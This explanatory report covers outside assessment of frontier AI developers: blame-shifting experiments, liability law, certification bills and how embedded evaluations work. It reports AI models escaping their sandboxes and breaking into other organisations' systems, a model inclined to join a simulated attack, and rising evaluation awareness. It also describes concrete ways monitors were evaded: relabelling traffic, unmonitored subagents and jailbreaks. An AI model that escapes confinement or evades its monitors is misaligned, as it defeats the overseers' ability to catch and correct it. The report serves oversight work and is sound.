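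By delegating to B, A avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment. The total hardly changed, as it would if people treated blame as a fixed sum, but the rules may have encouraged this. A recipient could take away at most 7 points, and when A chose the unfair split, 29 of the 71 recipients whose choices were recorded took all 7 from A. They couldn't have punished B as well without punishing A less. Adding a person can increase the total punishment. In a different experiment, reported in *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson announce the split. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both people more for unfair splits that the spokesperson announced. Garofalo and Rott traced the increase to the way spokespersons delivered the message.

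Bartling and Fischbacher also found that people delegate to escape punishment. Only 17% of the A players delegated when recipients couldn't punish anyone, compared with 56% when they could. After deductions for punishment, an A player who delegated could expect 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When other students played the game ten times, recipients kept sparing the delegators, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

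Delegation didn't make this game less fair overall. With punishment available, 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split when A could delegate and 38% when A could not. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which players, over repeated rounds, either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. In these experiments, by contrast, recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation as diffusion of responsibility, in which the person who hires feels less responsible and the agent feels they are only carrying out orders.

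That arrangement resembles a developer hiring its own assessor. An agent who wants more work has a reason to choose what the client would like, even if the client never asks. A developer could likewise get a lenient assessment by rehiring whichever firm had caused it the least trouble.

Bartling and Fischbacher's formula for responsibility shows how much the choice of assessor should matter. Each person's share is the amount their action raised the probability of the bad outcome, divided by the total increase caused by everyone involved. Suppose observers initially think there is a 30% chance that a dangerous model will reach the public. The company sends it to an assessor who passes 40% of such models, and a pass always leads to release. If the model passes, the company has raised the probability by 10 points and the assessor by 60, so the company bears one-seventh of the responsibility.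 If it had chosen an assessor who passes 90% of such models, it would have raised the probability by 60 points and would bear six-sevenths. The shares always add up to one, so the formula can't be used to determine whether blame is a fixed sum. But it explained 42% of the variation in punishment in the experiments, more than measures based on outcomes and intentions.

People may blame someone who delegates a decision less than the formula predicts. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports an experiment in which the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Delegating therefore guaranteed an unfair outcome, so by the formula all the responsibility should have stayed with the person who delegated. Participants nevertheless punished that person less than someone who had chosen an unfair outcome directly. An assessor that was certain to approve a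 model might similarly shield the model's developer from blame, and more easily if the public didn't know how lenient the assessor was.

These games differ from AI assessment in important ways. The players knew exactly what would happen and who had chosen it, while a developer takes a risk that may never lead to harm. B gained as much as A from the unfair split, whereas a good assessor should gain nothing from a release. Bartling and Fischbacher deliberately removed the ordinary reasons for delegating, such as the delegate's expertise, so their results don't show how much danger a skilled assessor would find. B also made the decision, while today's assessors only advise. Bartling and Fischbacher suspect that companies hire management consultants partly to take the blame for unpopular decisions, but they didn't test whether giving advice shifts blame. Punishment in a game also shows whom people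 blame, and they may blame someone who doesn't deserve it.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that embedded evaluators such as Accenture would not reduce its accountability and that they "help to make it more verifiable". This is right about the duty to explain, because Anthropic still has to justify its decisions and someone else can now check the justification. Anthropic expects evaluators to track the decisions that govern how it builds and deploys models, and to speak directly to employees. They could therefore learn who decided what, which Thompson found missing from the 11 September report.

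The statement can't determine whom the public would blame after a disaster, and the delegation experiments suggest that some of the blame would move to the evaluator. It may still help, because a company that has publicly kept responsibility for safety would look bad if it later blamed Accenture. But Thompson warns that when a leader "takes responsibility" for a failure, the leader usually suffers few consequences and the search for other responsible people often stops. A company's promise is even less specific than a leader's unless it names the people who would be accountable, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did for its final decisions.

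Many people who want outside testing also want developers to remain primarily responsible. In its *FLI Response to NIST* (2024), the Future of Life Institute asked the US standards agency to require external red teaming for powerful models while placing responsibility for managing risks "primarily on developers". The institute was comparing developers with the businesses and people who use their models, not with assessors. It argued that developers know the most about a system's training, behavior and vulnerabilities, and often keep that information from everyone else.

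An embedded evaluator would have some of the same knowledge, so by the institute's reasoning it should bear more responsibility than an outsider who sees only the finished model. That wouldn't reduce Anthropic's share, because an evaluator who discovers a fault can report it, but only Anthropic can fix the model or decide not to release it.

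## Who is liable when an assessed model causes harm?

Paying for harm is the only part of responsibility that people can divide, and in the United States judges and juries would make most of those decisions. Suppose a developer releases a model after an assessor tests whether it can help someone break into a well-defended network. Criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and several patients die. The families could sue the developer, the assessor or both, and the assessor's report would matter whichever they chose.

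### How a court would use the report

The families would probably sue the developer for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the deaths, and that they suffered a loss the law compensates. California defines the duty broadly. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI certification, states that people are generally responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care.

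Much of the argument would be about what counts as reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If an assessor reports a 2% chance that criminals will get past a safeguard and do $500 million of damage, the expected loss is $10 million. The developer would look careless if it skipped a $1 million fix that the assessor said would remove the danger. If a competent assessor had instead searched hard and found no way past the safeguard, the developer would have had good reason to think the probability was much lower, and its decision not to spend more would look reasonable.

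A favourable report would be evidence that the developer took care, but it wouldn't prove that the care was reasonable, even if every other developer relied on the same kind of test. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable. The victims' families could argue that the AI industry's usual safety tests also fall short. They could also challenge the report itself, for instance because the assessor tested an earlier version of the model or had only a week for testing.

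Victims who sue might still lose. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers are liable only if they omit a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the injury. He thinks a developer that had done the standard red teaming and evaluations would probably not be liable for a massive scam run on a jailbroken model, even if its engineers knew that the guardrails were unlikely to hold. After a car accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects that they similarly won't ask whether a developer should have released such a model at all.

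An unfavourable report would help the families a lot. If the assessor had warned that criminals could use the model against hospitals, the developer could hardly call the attack unforeseeable. If the assessor had recommended a fix, the families could point to a specific precaution. Proof that a company knew of a danger can also lead to punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), Ford's own crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable, and the company knew of cheap ways to protect it. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, which an appeals court upheld. Weil's prediction about engineers who know their guardrails are weak is plausible if nobody has better guardrails, but less so if an assessor has described a particular flaw and the developer has declined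 to make a cheap repair.

Developers have a reason not to look for problems, because testing can create such evidence. A developer might leave hospitals out of the assessor's instructions, or have its lawyers commission the test in the hope of keeping the results confidential. A court can still order the developer to disclose them. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a federal court made the bank hand over a report by the security firm Mandiant, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. Avoiding tests is also risky if competitors run them, because the families could cite the competitors' practice as evidence of what a careful company does.

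### Can victims sue the assessor?

Liability depends on who is suing and what they lost. A developer that relied on a careless test could sue the assessor for breach of contract, but contracts for professional services often cap damages, sometimes at the amount of the fee.

An investor who bought shares because of a favourable report would find it harder to recover losses from the assessor. The leading case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified the balance sheet of an insolvent rubber importer. Ultramares, relying on the balance sheet, lent the importer money and lost it when the importer went bankrupt. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim. Its chief judge, Benjamin Cardozo, feared that accountants would face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The lender could still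 sue for fraud, which could include certifying accounts without genuinely believing in them. Many states have since allowed negligence claims by a limited group of people, such as a lender for whom the accountant knowingly prepared the report. Under these rules, an assessor that publishes its findings would probably owe little to an investor it had never heard of.

The patients' families would have a better chance, because courts protect people from physical injury more readily than from financial loss. They could rely on the doctrine of negligent undertaking, which applies to someone who agrees to provide a service, should recognise that other people's safety depends on it, and does it carelessly. The families would also have to show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the assessor had taken over a duty the developer owed them, or that the harm happened because someone relied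 on the assessor's work.

Courts have applied similar reasoning to inspectors and certifiers. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against an insurer that had carelessly inspected a building site where a hoist fell during a work shift, even though the insurer had no obligation to inspect the site. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

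The families in the hospital case could show reliance if the developer skipped its own tests because it trusted the assessor, but they would struggle to connect the assessor to the deaths if the developer ignored the report. An assessor's legal risk therefore grows with its influence, and an assessor that could block a release would face more risk than one that only gives advice.

The assessor can partly protect itself by stating exactly what it agreed to test, because the doctrine covers only the service it undertook. A cap on damages in its contract with the developer wouldn't limit the families' claim, since they never signed the contract. The developer could promise to cover any judgment against the assessor, but that promise would be worth little if the same disaster bankrupted the developer. The developer's bankruptcy would be especially dangerous for the assessor in California, where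 any defendant who shares the fault can owe all of a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, though each owes only its own share of the compensation for pain and grief. An assessor that was 5% at fault could owe all the economic losses if it were the only defendant with any money left.

An assessor held liable for a catastrophe would have little money to pay the victims. Suppose a non-profit assessor has $20 million in assets and $10 million of insurance, and the damages come to $5 billion. Victims could recover at most 0.6% of their losses from it. The assessor would close whether it owed $50 million or $5 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent a moderately bad accident. The threat might also lead it to avoid the most dangerous subjects or to hedge its findings until they are useless.

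The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would remove most of this threat for independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to assess the largest developers. A licensed organisation would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". Victims who had lost only property would therefore have no claim against it. Other victims would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and they generally couldn't demand the assessor's documents until a judge had decided whether to dismiss the case.

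The immunity would cover harm from what the bill calls a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Oddly, a careless assessor could apparently face an ordinary negligence suit if three patients died, but not if three hundred did. The immunity is easier to defend as a way of making sure that assessors exist, since a small organisation could never pay for three hundred deaths anyway and would instead risk losing its licence.

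In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry associations instead called for a framework in which AI auditors would face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. That would help developers that receive bad advice, but it would help victims only if the auditors had insurance or enough money to pay.

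### Certificates as a legal defence

Under ordinary negligence law, a developer finds out whether it was careful enough only after someone has been hurt. Some people want to let developers find out in advance by earning a certificate with legal force.

The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers against them. Developers that volunteered and were certified would get a "safe harbour", or protection from lawsuits, when a customer misused their model to harm someone. Ball compares AI with the telephone network, whose operators don't owe compensation to people defrauded over the phone. The protection wouldn't cover developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from a model that escaped during the developer's own tests and began defrauding people. Ball suggests that legislators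 could weaken or remove the protection for very large harms, such as those above $500 million in property damage.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, sponsored a California bill with a similar purpose, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. The March 2025 version would have given developers a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage if a private body approved by the attorney general had certified the model, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The defence also covered businesses that used the model. After criticism from the Judiciary Committee's staff, McNerney agreed to replace it with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless the victim produced evidence to the contrary. The committee approved the bill 10–0, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's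 *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). But the bill was held in committee on May 23, 2025, according to BillTrack50, and later versions left the presumption out.

The governor signed a much weaker law on September 9, 2026. According to its text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, and the state has until January 2028 to decide how to choose verification organisations. The table applies each version to the hospital case.

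| Rule | What the families must prove if the model was certified or audited | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The developer didn't take reasonable care | Existing law |
| Ball's proposal | The developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | Policy paper |
| SB 813, March 2025 | The developer's misconduct was intentional | Replaced in 2025 |
| SB 813, May 2025 | The developer didn't take reasonable care, with evidence that overcomes the presumption | Abandoned |
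| SB 813, September 2026 | The developer didn't take reasonable care, and the court may consider the audit | Enacted |

The enacted clause doesn't specify whether an audit should help the plaintiff or the defendant. It is close to the position of the Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the original bill because courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards.

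The abandoned presumption might not have changed much either. Families suing for negligence already have to prove that the developer was careless, and the 2025 text let them overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption would probably have helped developers mainly in practical ways. Families without access to the company's records might have lost before they could obtain any, and jurors might have been swayed by learning that the law presumed the company careful. A legislature could make the presumption much stronger by requiring clear and convincing evidence to overcome it.

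Fathom still supports a presumption. At a panel in February 2026, its vice president Shana Mansbach said verification could establish a presumption that a company had met a heightened standard of care, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). She said companies should seek verification for clearer liability, access to insurance, and a seal that would attract customers such as school superintendents. Fathom also welcomed the FRONTIER Act, which was pending in a House committee in September 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, mentions no presumption in favour of developers and says the bill would preserve generally applicable state laws, which should include negligence law.

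Critics say that a certificate with legal force shields companies from liability, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff made this case against the March 2025 version of SB 813. In their example, a company notices serious problems with certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover damages from the company or the developer only by proving intent to harm. Businesses would therefore have a reason not to examine certified software, since problems they didn't know about couldn't be used to prove intent. The staff also predicted that developers would do the minimum needed for a certificate, and that certifiers competing for their business would lower that minimum.

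A presumption is less open to this objection, because victims can still win by proving carelessness. But any protection that saves a developer money also reduces its reason to take precautions that the certifier doesn't require. Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million in damages over a model's lifetime, and a $15 million safety measure would reduce that to $20 million. Adopting the measure would save the developer $5 million overall. If a certificate halves any damages the developer expects to pay, the measure would reduce them by only $10 million and still cost $15 million, so the developer would have a financial reason to skip it. Unless the certifier requires that measure or something better, the model ends up more dangerous than it would have been without the certificate.

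How much a certificate would weaken deterrence depends on how strong negligence law already is. If Weil is right that standard testing already protects developers from most claims, a certificate would remove little deterrence, but developers would also have little reason to seek one. If negligence law is a serious threat, developers would want a certificate because it would protect them from claims, but that protection would also remove much of their incentive to be careful. In that case, the certificate's value to the public depends on whether the certifier requires more than the developer would have done anyway to avoid being sued.

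### Harm too large for one company to pay

Even a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could cause more damage than it could pay for. Lawyers call a defendant in this position "judgment-proof". Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and notes that AI could help someone spread a worse virus. A company that would go bankrupt after causing $500 billion of damage has no further financial reason to prevent $5 trillion of damage, and the victims would bear the losses it couldn't pay for.

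Weil wants courts to act before such a disaster happens. He would make developers of advanced AI strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm they caused even if they had been careful, and would require insurance. A favourable assessment would then be no defence, although it might still help a developer find and fix a danger. Weil would add punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for their injuries and for the risk that a similar system might have caused a catastrophe.

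Punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are common. Suppose a company can pay at most $10 billion in any one case. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages could make developers take account of a $10 trillion disaster. If there are only ten, they could cover no more than $100 billion. Courts would also need an estimate of how much worse each incident could have been, which outside assessors might help to provide.

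Friedman would instead make the rest of the industry pay what the responsible company couldn't. He models this "shared residual liability" on the funds that American states use to pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose a disaster causes $500 billion of damage and the responsible company can pay $200 billion. Three other developers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would owe $150 billion, $90 billion and $60 billion of the remaining $300 billion.

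Developers would then have a financial interest in one another's safety. Friedman expects them to share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in their models, and perhaps to agree on safety practices and outside audits. They could also form a mutual insurance fund, as many large law firms have done, and charge riskier members more. A company that today would be pleased to see a competitor skip safety tests might instead insist that the competitor hire a strict assessor.

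Sharing the cost of damage could also make a company less careful, because others would pay for part of its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company pay everything it can before the others pay anything. He would consider exceptions, for example if the company were close to an important safety breakthrough and its failure would do more harm than good. He also suggests treating the others' payments as loans. And he notes that companies already put other people's money at risk, because when they cause damage they can't pay for, the victims bear the loss.

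Competitors might still be poor monitors, because they don't see each other's unreleased models and each would gain only part of the benefit of any monitoring it paid for. In the example, the developer with a 20% share would save $60 billion by preventing the disaster, while the other two would together save $240 billion without doing anything. An outside assessor that they all paid for would reduce both problems.

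The scheme also applies only after a court has held somebody liable, and Friedman accepts that it would have little effect if courts rarely did so. After a disaster, the other developers would have a reason to help the responsible company win in court, since winning would save them money too. A legal presumption in favour of certified developers would make that more likely. Competitors could then limit what they might owe either by making sure that assessors were strict enough to prevent a disaster or by making sure that every developer had a certificate to show a judge, and the certificate would usually be cheaper.

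## How is outside assessment organised?

The developer and the assessor agree on terms before testing begins, and these terms largely determine what the assessor can find and how much of it the public learns. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the terms usually appear in one-off contracts that outsiders rarely see, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses private information.

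### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a developer has thousands of AI agents writing code and running experiments inside the company. Each agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from the internet and sensitive systems. Programs called monitors read what the agents do and flag anything suspicious. The developer invites an assessor to find out whether the monitors would catch an agent that tries to get out of its sandbox.

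The two sides first agree on the scope, which the developer can heavily influence because it knows its own weak points and the assessor doesn't. If the assessment covers only how well the monitors recognise an escape attempt, the assessor may never learn that some agents have no monitor, or that nobody reads the warnings at weekends. The developer also decides when to invite an assessor. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that a developer who decides case by case may commission reviews when it expects good news. Most of them work at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance.

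The contract sets out what the assessor may see, how it must protect that information and which conflicts of interest it must disclose. The developer may also promise not to sue over honest testing within the agreed scope. Some contracts could include an exit clause, which lets the developer withdraw before the findings are published. If ten developers commission reviews, and the four with unfavourable reviews use their exit clauses, the public sees only six favourable reports. Charnock and colleagues describe one version in which the developer could block the findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the review, so readers would at least know that four reports were missing.

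Next, the developer vets the assessor's staff, issues them laptops and accounts, and decides which systems they may enter. Working on site can make deep access safer, because nobody has to send credentials over the internet, where a thief could intercept them and use them to steal the model or remove its safeguards. But a developer can slow the work by making assessors wait for each permission. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that assessors also need to keep some of their tests private. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to answer them well without making it any safer. This need conflicts with ordinary security, because a company that logs everything on an assessor's laptop can also read the tests.

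Once inside, the assessor tries to get past the monitors. METR did this in its three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. It found that the monitors watched only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, so changing one setting that controlled the label hid an agent's traffic from them. The monitors also missed all subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. Simple jailbreaks got past the monitors even after a warning about the attack. METR described the labelling flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a good argument for working on site.

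Interviews and documents can reveal things that tests miss. An engineer may remember that the team switched off a monitor because it raised too many false alarms, and an incident log may show how long a past warning went unread. The developer influences this evidence too, by choosing which employees to make available and which documents its lawyers will release. Employees may also censor themselves, or move a sensitive discussion to a channel the assessor can't see. An assessor who can run tests, question staff and read records has a better chance of noticing that something has been withheld, because the test results, interviews and records may contradict each other.

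The assessor then shows a draft to the developer, who can correct mistakes and ask for sensitive details to be removed. Some redactions are clearly reasonable, since a report that explained how to evade the monitors would help attackers. But Charnock and colleagues expect disagreements over what belongs in a report. A developer might want to leave out a near miss because it caused no harm, even though it exposed an important weakness.

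The developer decides how to respond to the findings. METR identified the bug that hid subagents from Anthropic's monitors, and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours later. METR's public report didn't describe a procedure for cases where Anthropic refused to fix a problem. Readers of a published report depend on the assessor to tell them whether the redactions affected its conclusions. The assessor should also return to test the repairs, but after a one-off review it needs a new invitation. METR and Anthropic had only tentatively planned a follow-up to the pilot.

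### Four forms of assessment

Most assessments ask much less of the developer than this one.

| Form | What the assessor works with | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | The model, through an interface | What the model can do and whether its safeguards resist attack | How the company uses and supervises models internally |
| Reviewing a risk report | The developer's written case and some of the evidence behind it | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Mistakes in running the tests, and facts the developer left out |
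| Checking compliance | The safety framework and records of what the company did | Whether the company followed its own rules | Whether the rules are good enough |
| Embedded evaluation | Live systems, staff and internal records | Whether precautions work in practice | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Testing through an interface is the easiest to arrange, and assessors have had anything from less than a week before release to more than 20 working days. They choose their own methods, so they may notice what the developer's tests missed. However, OpenAI notes that an agent's performance can change with its "harness", the surrounding software that controls how it uses tools and recovers from mistakes. An assessor with a poor harness could conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

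A reviewer of a risk report follows the developer's reasoning from the test results to the conclusion and looks for weak steps. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, a developer might report that its model solved few "capture the flag" exercises, in which players search a vulnerable computer system for a hidden piece of text, and conclude that the model couldn't break into a real network. The reviewer would ask whether the exercises measure skill at attacking networks or only at solving puzzles. To find out whether the test was run incorrectly, an assessor has to repeat it with a nearly identical model and the exact instructions. The Forum reports that repeating tests often exposes errors in the original work, or shows that a small change in wording alters the result.

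*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had by then committed to commissioning such reviews. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, would keep the risk under control. For example, if a framework requires a test every six months of whether a model could help make a virus, a company could comply by running one on time that contains only textbook questions, even though the results would reveal little about the model's ability to help.

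Because developers write their own frameworks, they can make compliance easier by promising less. Anthropic's policy provides for evaluations by outsiders "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's framework uses the same phrase, and OpenAI's promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". Even if a company hired no assessor, a reviewer would struggle to show that it had broken such a promise. Legislators can set requirements that a company cannot weaken by rewriting its framework. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other subjects, their use of third parties, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

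### Why tests of finished models come too late

Apollo Research argues that testing a model shortly before release misses some of the worst dangers, because they may arise while only the company's staff are using it. A model might start running on the company's computers without authorisation, or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the precautions around a model, such as whether monitors cover every agent and how staff respond to warnings, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

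The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 supports both points. OpenAI was still testing the models internally when they escaped their sandbox, so an assessor waiting for a finished version would have arrived after the break-in. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on the cybersecurity tests involved. Testing the finished model might have shown that it was good at hacking, but not that OpenAI had left those tests unmonitored.

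Apollo's other concern is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. To counter it, Apollo Research (2026) wants assessors to have deeper access, including "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Apollo also proposes that outsiders assess the training run itself, including copies of the model saved along the way, the tasks the model practised on, the behaviour that was rewarded, and how the developer reacted to warning signs.

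A model's training history matters because a bad tendency can grow during training and then disappear from view, for instance if the model stops writing down its plans. The rate at which OpenAI's o3 remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. If later training had taught it to stop making such remarks, an assessor who saw only the final version might have found a reassuringly low rate. An assessor with the earlier copies would have seen the rise and sudden fall and asked what caused them.

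Some of this work can be done from outside the company. A developer can offer saved copies of a model through the same kind of interface as a finished one, so that outsiders can test them while training continues. Apollo has also suggested that developers could begin by running an assessor's tests themselves. That would help with timing, but outsiders couldn't use it to check whether the company's monitors were switched on.

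It is harder to know whether an embedded evaluator would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Four months earlier METR had found unmonitored agents at Anthropic, so an assessor at OpenAI might well have found the unmonitored tests. But an embedded assessor can still miss problems by looking in the wrong place. METR's tester examined only part of Anthropic's monitoring and was not there to test its sandboxes. Anthropic later disclosed three incidents in which models in cybersecurity tests had reached the internet through misconfigured environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

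### GovAI's seven questions

Charnock and colleagues draw on earlier AI evaluations and on inspections in industries such as banking and nuclear power to set out seven questions that a developer and an embedded evaluator have to settle.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intend | All of these, as a minimum |
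| How should they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | From all of them, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long should they stay? | For a fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When should they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | On a schedule and after major events, if they can't yet stay continuously |
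| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree them beforehand, and leave editorial control with the evaluators |
| What should the public learn? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, or the detailed findings | Detailed findings, at least every three months |
| Who should hear about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually government |

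The evaluators would assess whether an agent would try to do harm, whether it could, and whether anyone would notice in time. So far they have the most experience with the last question. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tested sandboxes and permissions, and they expect developers to be nervous about showing outsiders exactly how they confine their agents.

Checking whether a model would try to do harm may be even harder, because evaluators would need expertise comparable to that of a developer's senior researchers. There is some evidence that developers need a second opinion. Anthropic's automated tests failed to detect severe misalignment in Hacker-Opus, an experimental model that showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to ask the company's researchers whether their current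 methods will still work in three, six and twelve months. The answers would only be forecasts, but they could help a company see that its precautions would soon be inadequate for its models.

The argument for keeping evaluators at a company continuously is that AI companies change quickly. Suppose evaluators visit for three weeks in every thirteen, and a careless update leaves some agents unmonitored for two weeks. If the update could happen at any time, the chance that the gap overlaps with a visit is (3 + 2)/13, or about 38%, and the evaluators would still have to find it. A developer that knew the schedule could also avoid risky changes during visits. Evaluators who stayed all year would at least be present during every gap, and would already know the systems if something went wrong. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident,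 their planned two days at OpenAI became six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits.

Other industries already have permanent inspectors. American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two at every power plant. Those inspectors have legal authority, whereas an embedded evaluator is there with the company's permission. Evaluators who share an office with the staff for years may also become reluctant to embarrass them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' own colleagues outside the company should regularly review the findings, and that evaluators could rotate, although a newcomer would have to learn the systems from the beginning. Few organisations have enough qualified people to do either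 at several developers at once.

The quarterly reports would describe the evidence, the evaluators' access, the remaining uncertainties and any recommendations the developer hadn't yet carried out. Quarterly is also the default under California's SB 53, which requires developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not a finding just because it looked bad, and the evaluators would say whether the redacted material mattered to their conclusions. The developer would publish its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepted and reasons for rejecting the others. Readers could then check the next quarter's report to see whether the developer had made the changes it promised.

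Charnock and colleagues propose escalating serious problems in steps. Evaluators would first tell a named executive, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be formally accountable for the response. If the problem was especially grave or remained unsolved, it would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases the evaluators would send a largely unredacted report to a government body, but the researchers treat this as a later addition, because developers may refuse to take part voluntarily if doing so could get them reported to a regulator. They don't specify how serious a problem must be to move to the next step, and a developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about that during an emergency.

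Working through the steps could also take too long. The Hugging Face break-in unfolded over a weekend, and an evaluator who noticed on Saturday might still have been waiting for the executive's reply on Monday. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards. This would let them go to directors without waiting for management to fail, but it would help only if evaluators could reach directors quickly and the directors were willing to overrule the executives.

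Each of these conditions makes an invitation less attractive to the developer. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary assessments can expose a well-intentioned company to bad publicity and lawsuits, while a company that refuses them keeps its problems private. They still think the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, partly because finding a fault early is cheaper than an incident. OpenAI, for example, said the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This argument should give a developer reason to want a thorough assessment, but it gives much less reason to publish one, since the company could fix the same faults after reading a private report.

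### Checking one claim at a time

Apollo Research proposes organising outside assessment around the developer's safety claims. The developer states a claim, and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it. Otherwise, an evaluator could work inside a company for a year and learn a great deal about it without finding out whether its models are safe.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about subversion that a developer should be able to make confidently if it is to continue safely. Subversion here means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors.

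1. Training didn't give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project at OpenAI that investigates a question based on each claim.

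The developer might claim, for example, that it would detect subversive reasoning. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. The evaluator would first have to make the claim more precise, because "detect" might mean that a monitor raises a flag or that a person reads the flag in time to stop the agent. If the developer means the latter, the claim holds only if the model writes down what it is really planning, a monitor is reading, the monitor recognises the plan, and somebody acts on the warning.

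The evaluator can test each of these. To see whether a model writes down its plans, the evaluator could tell the model to pursue a hidden goal without mentioning that goal, and count how often the model succeeds. The evaluator could also check how the developer trained the model. Anthropic has reported that a technical error made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Rewarding a model this way might teach it to write what earns a reward instead of what it is thinking.

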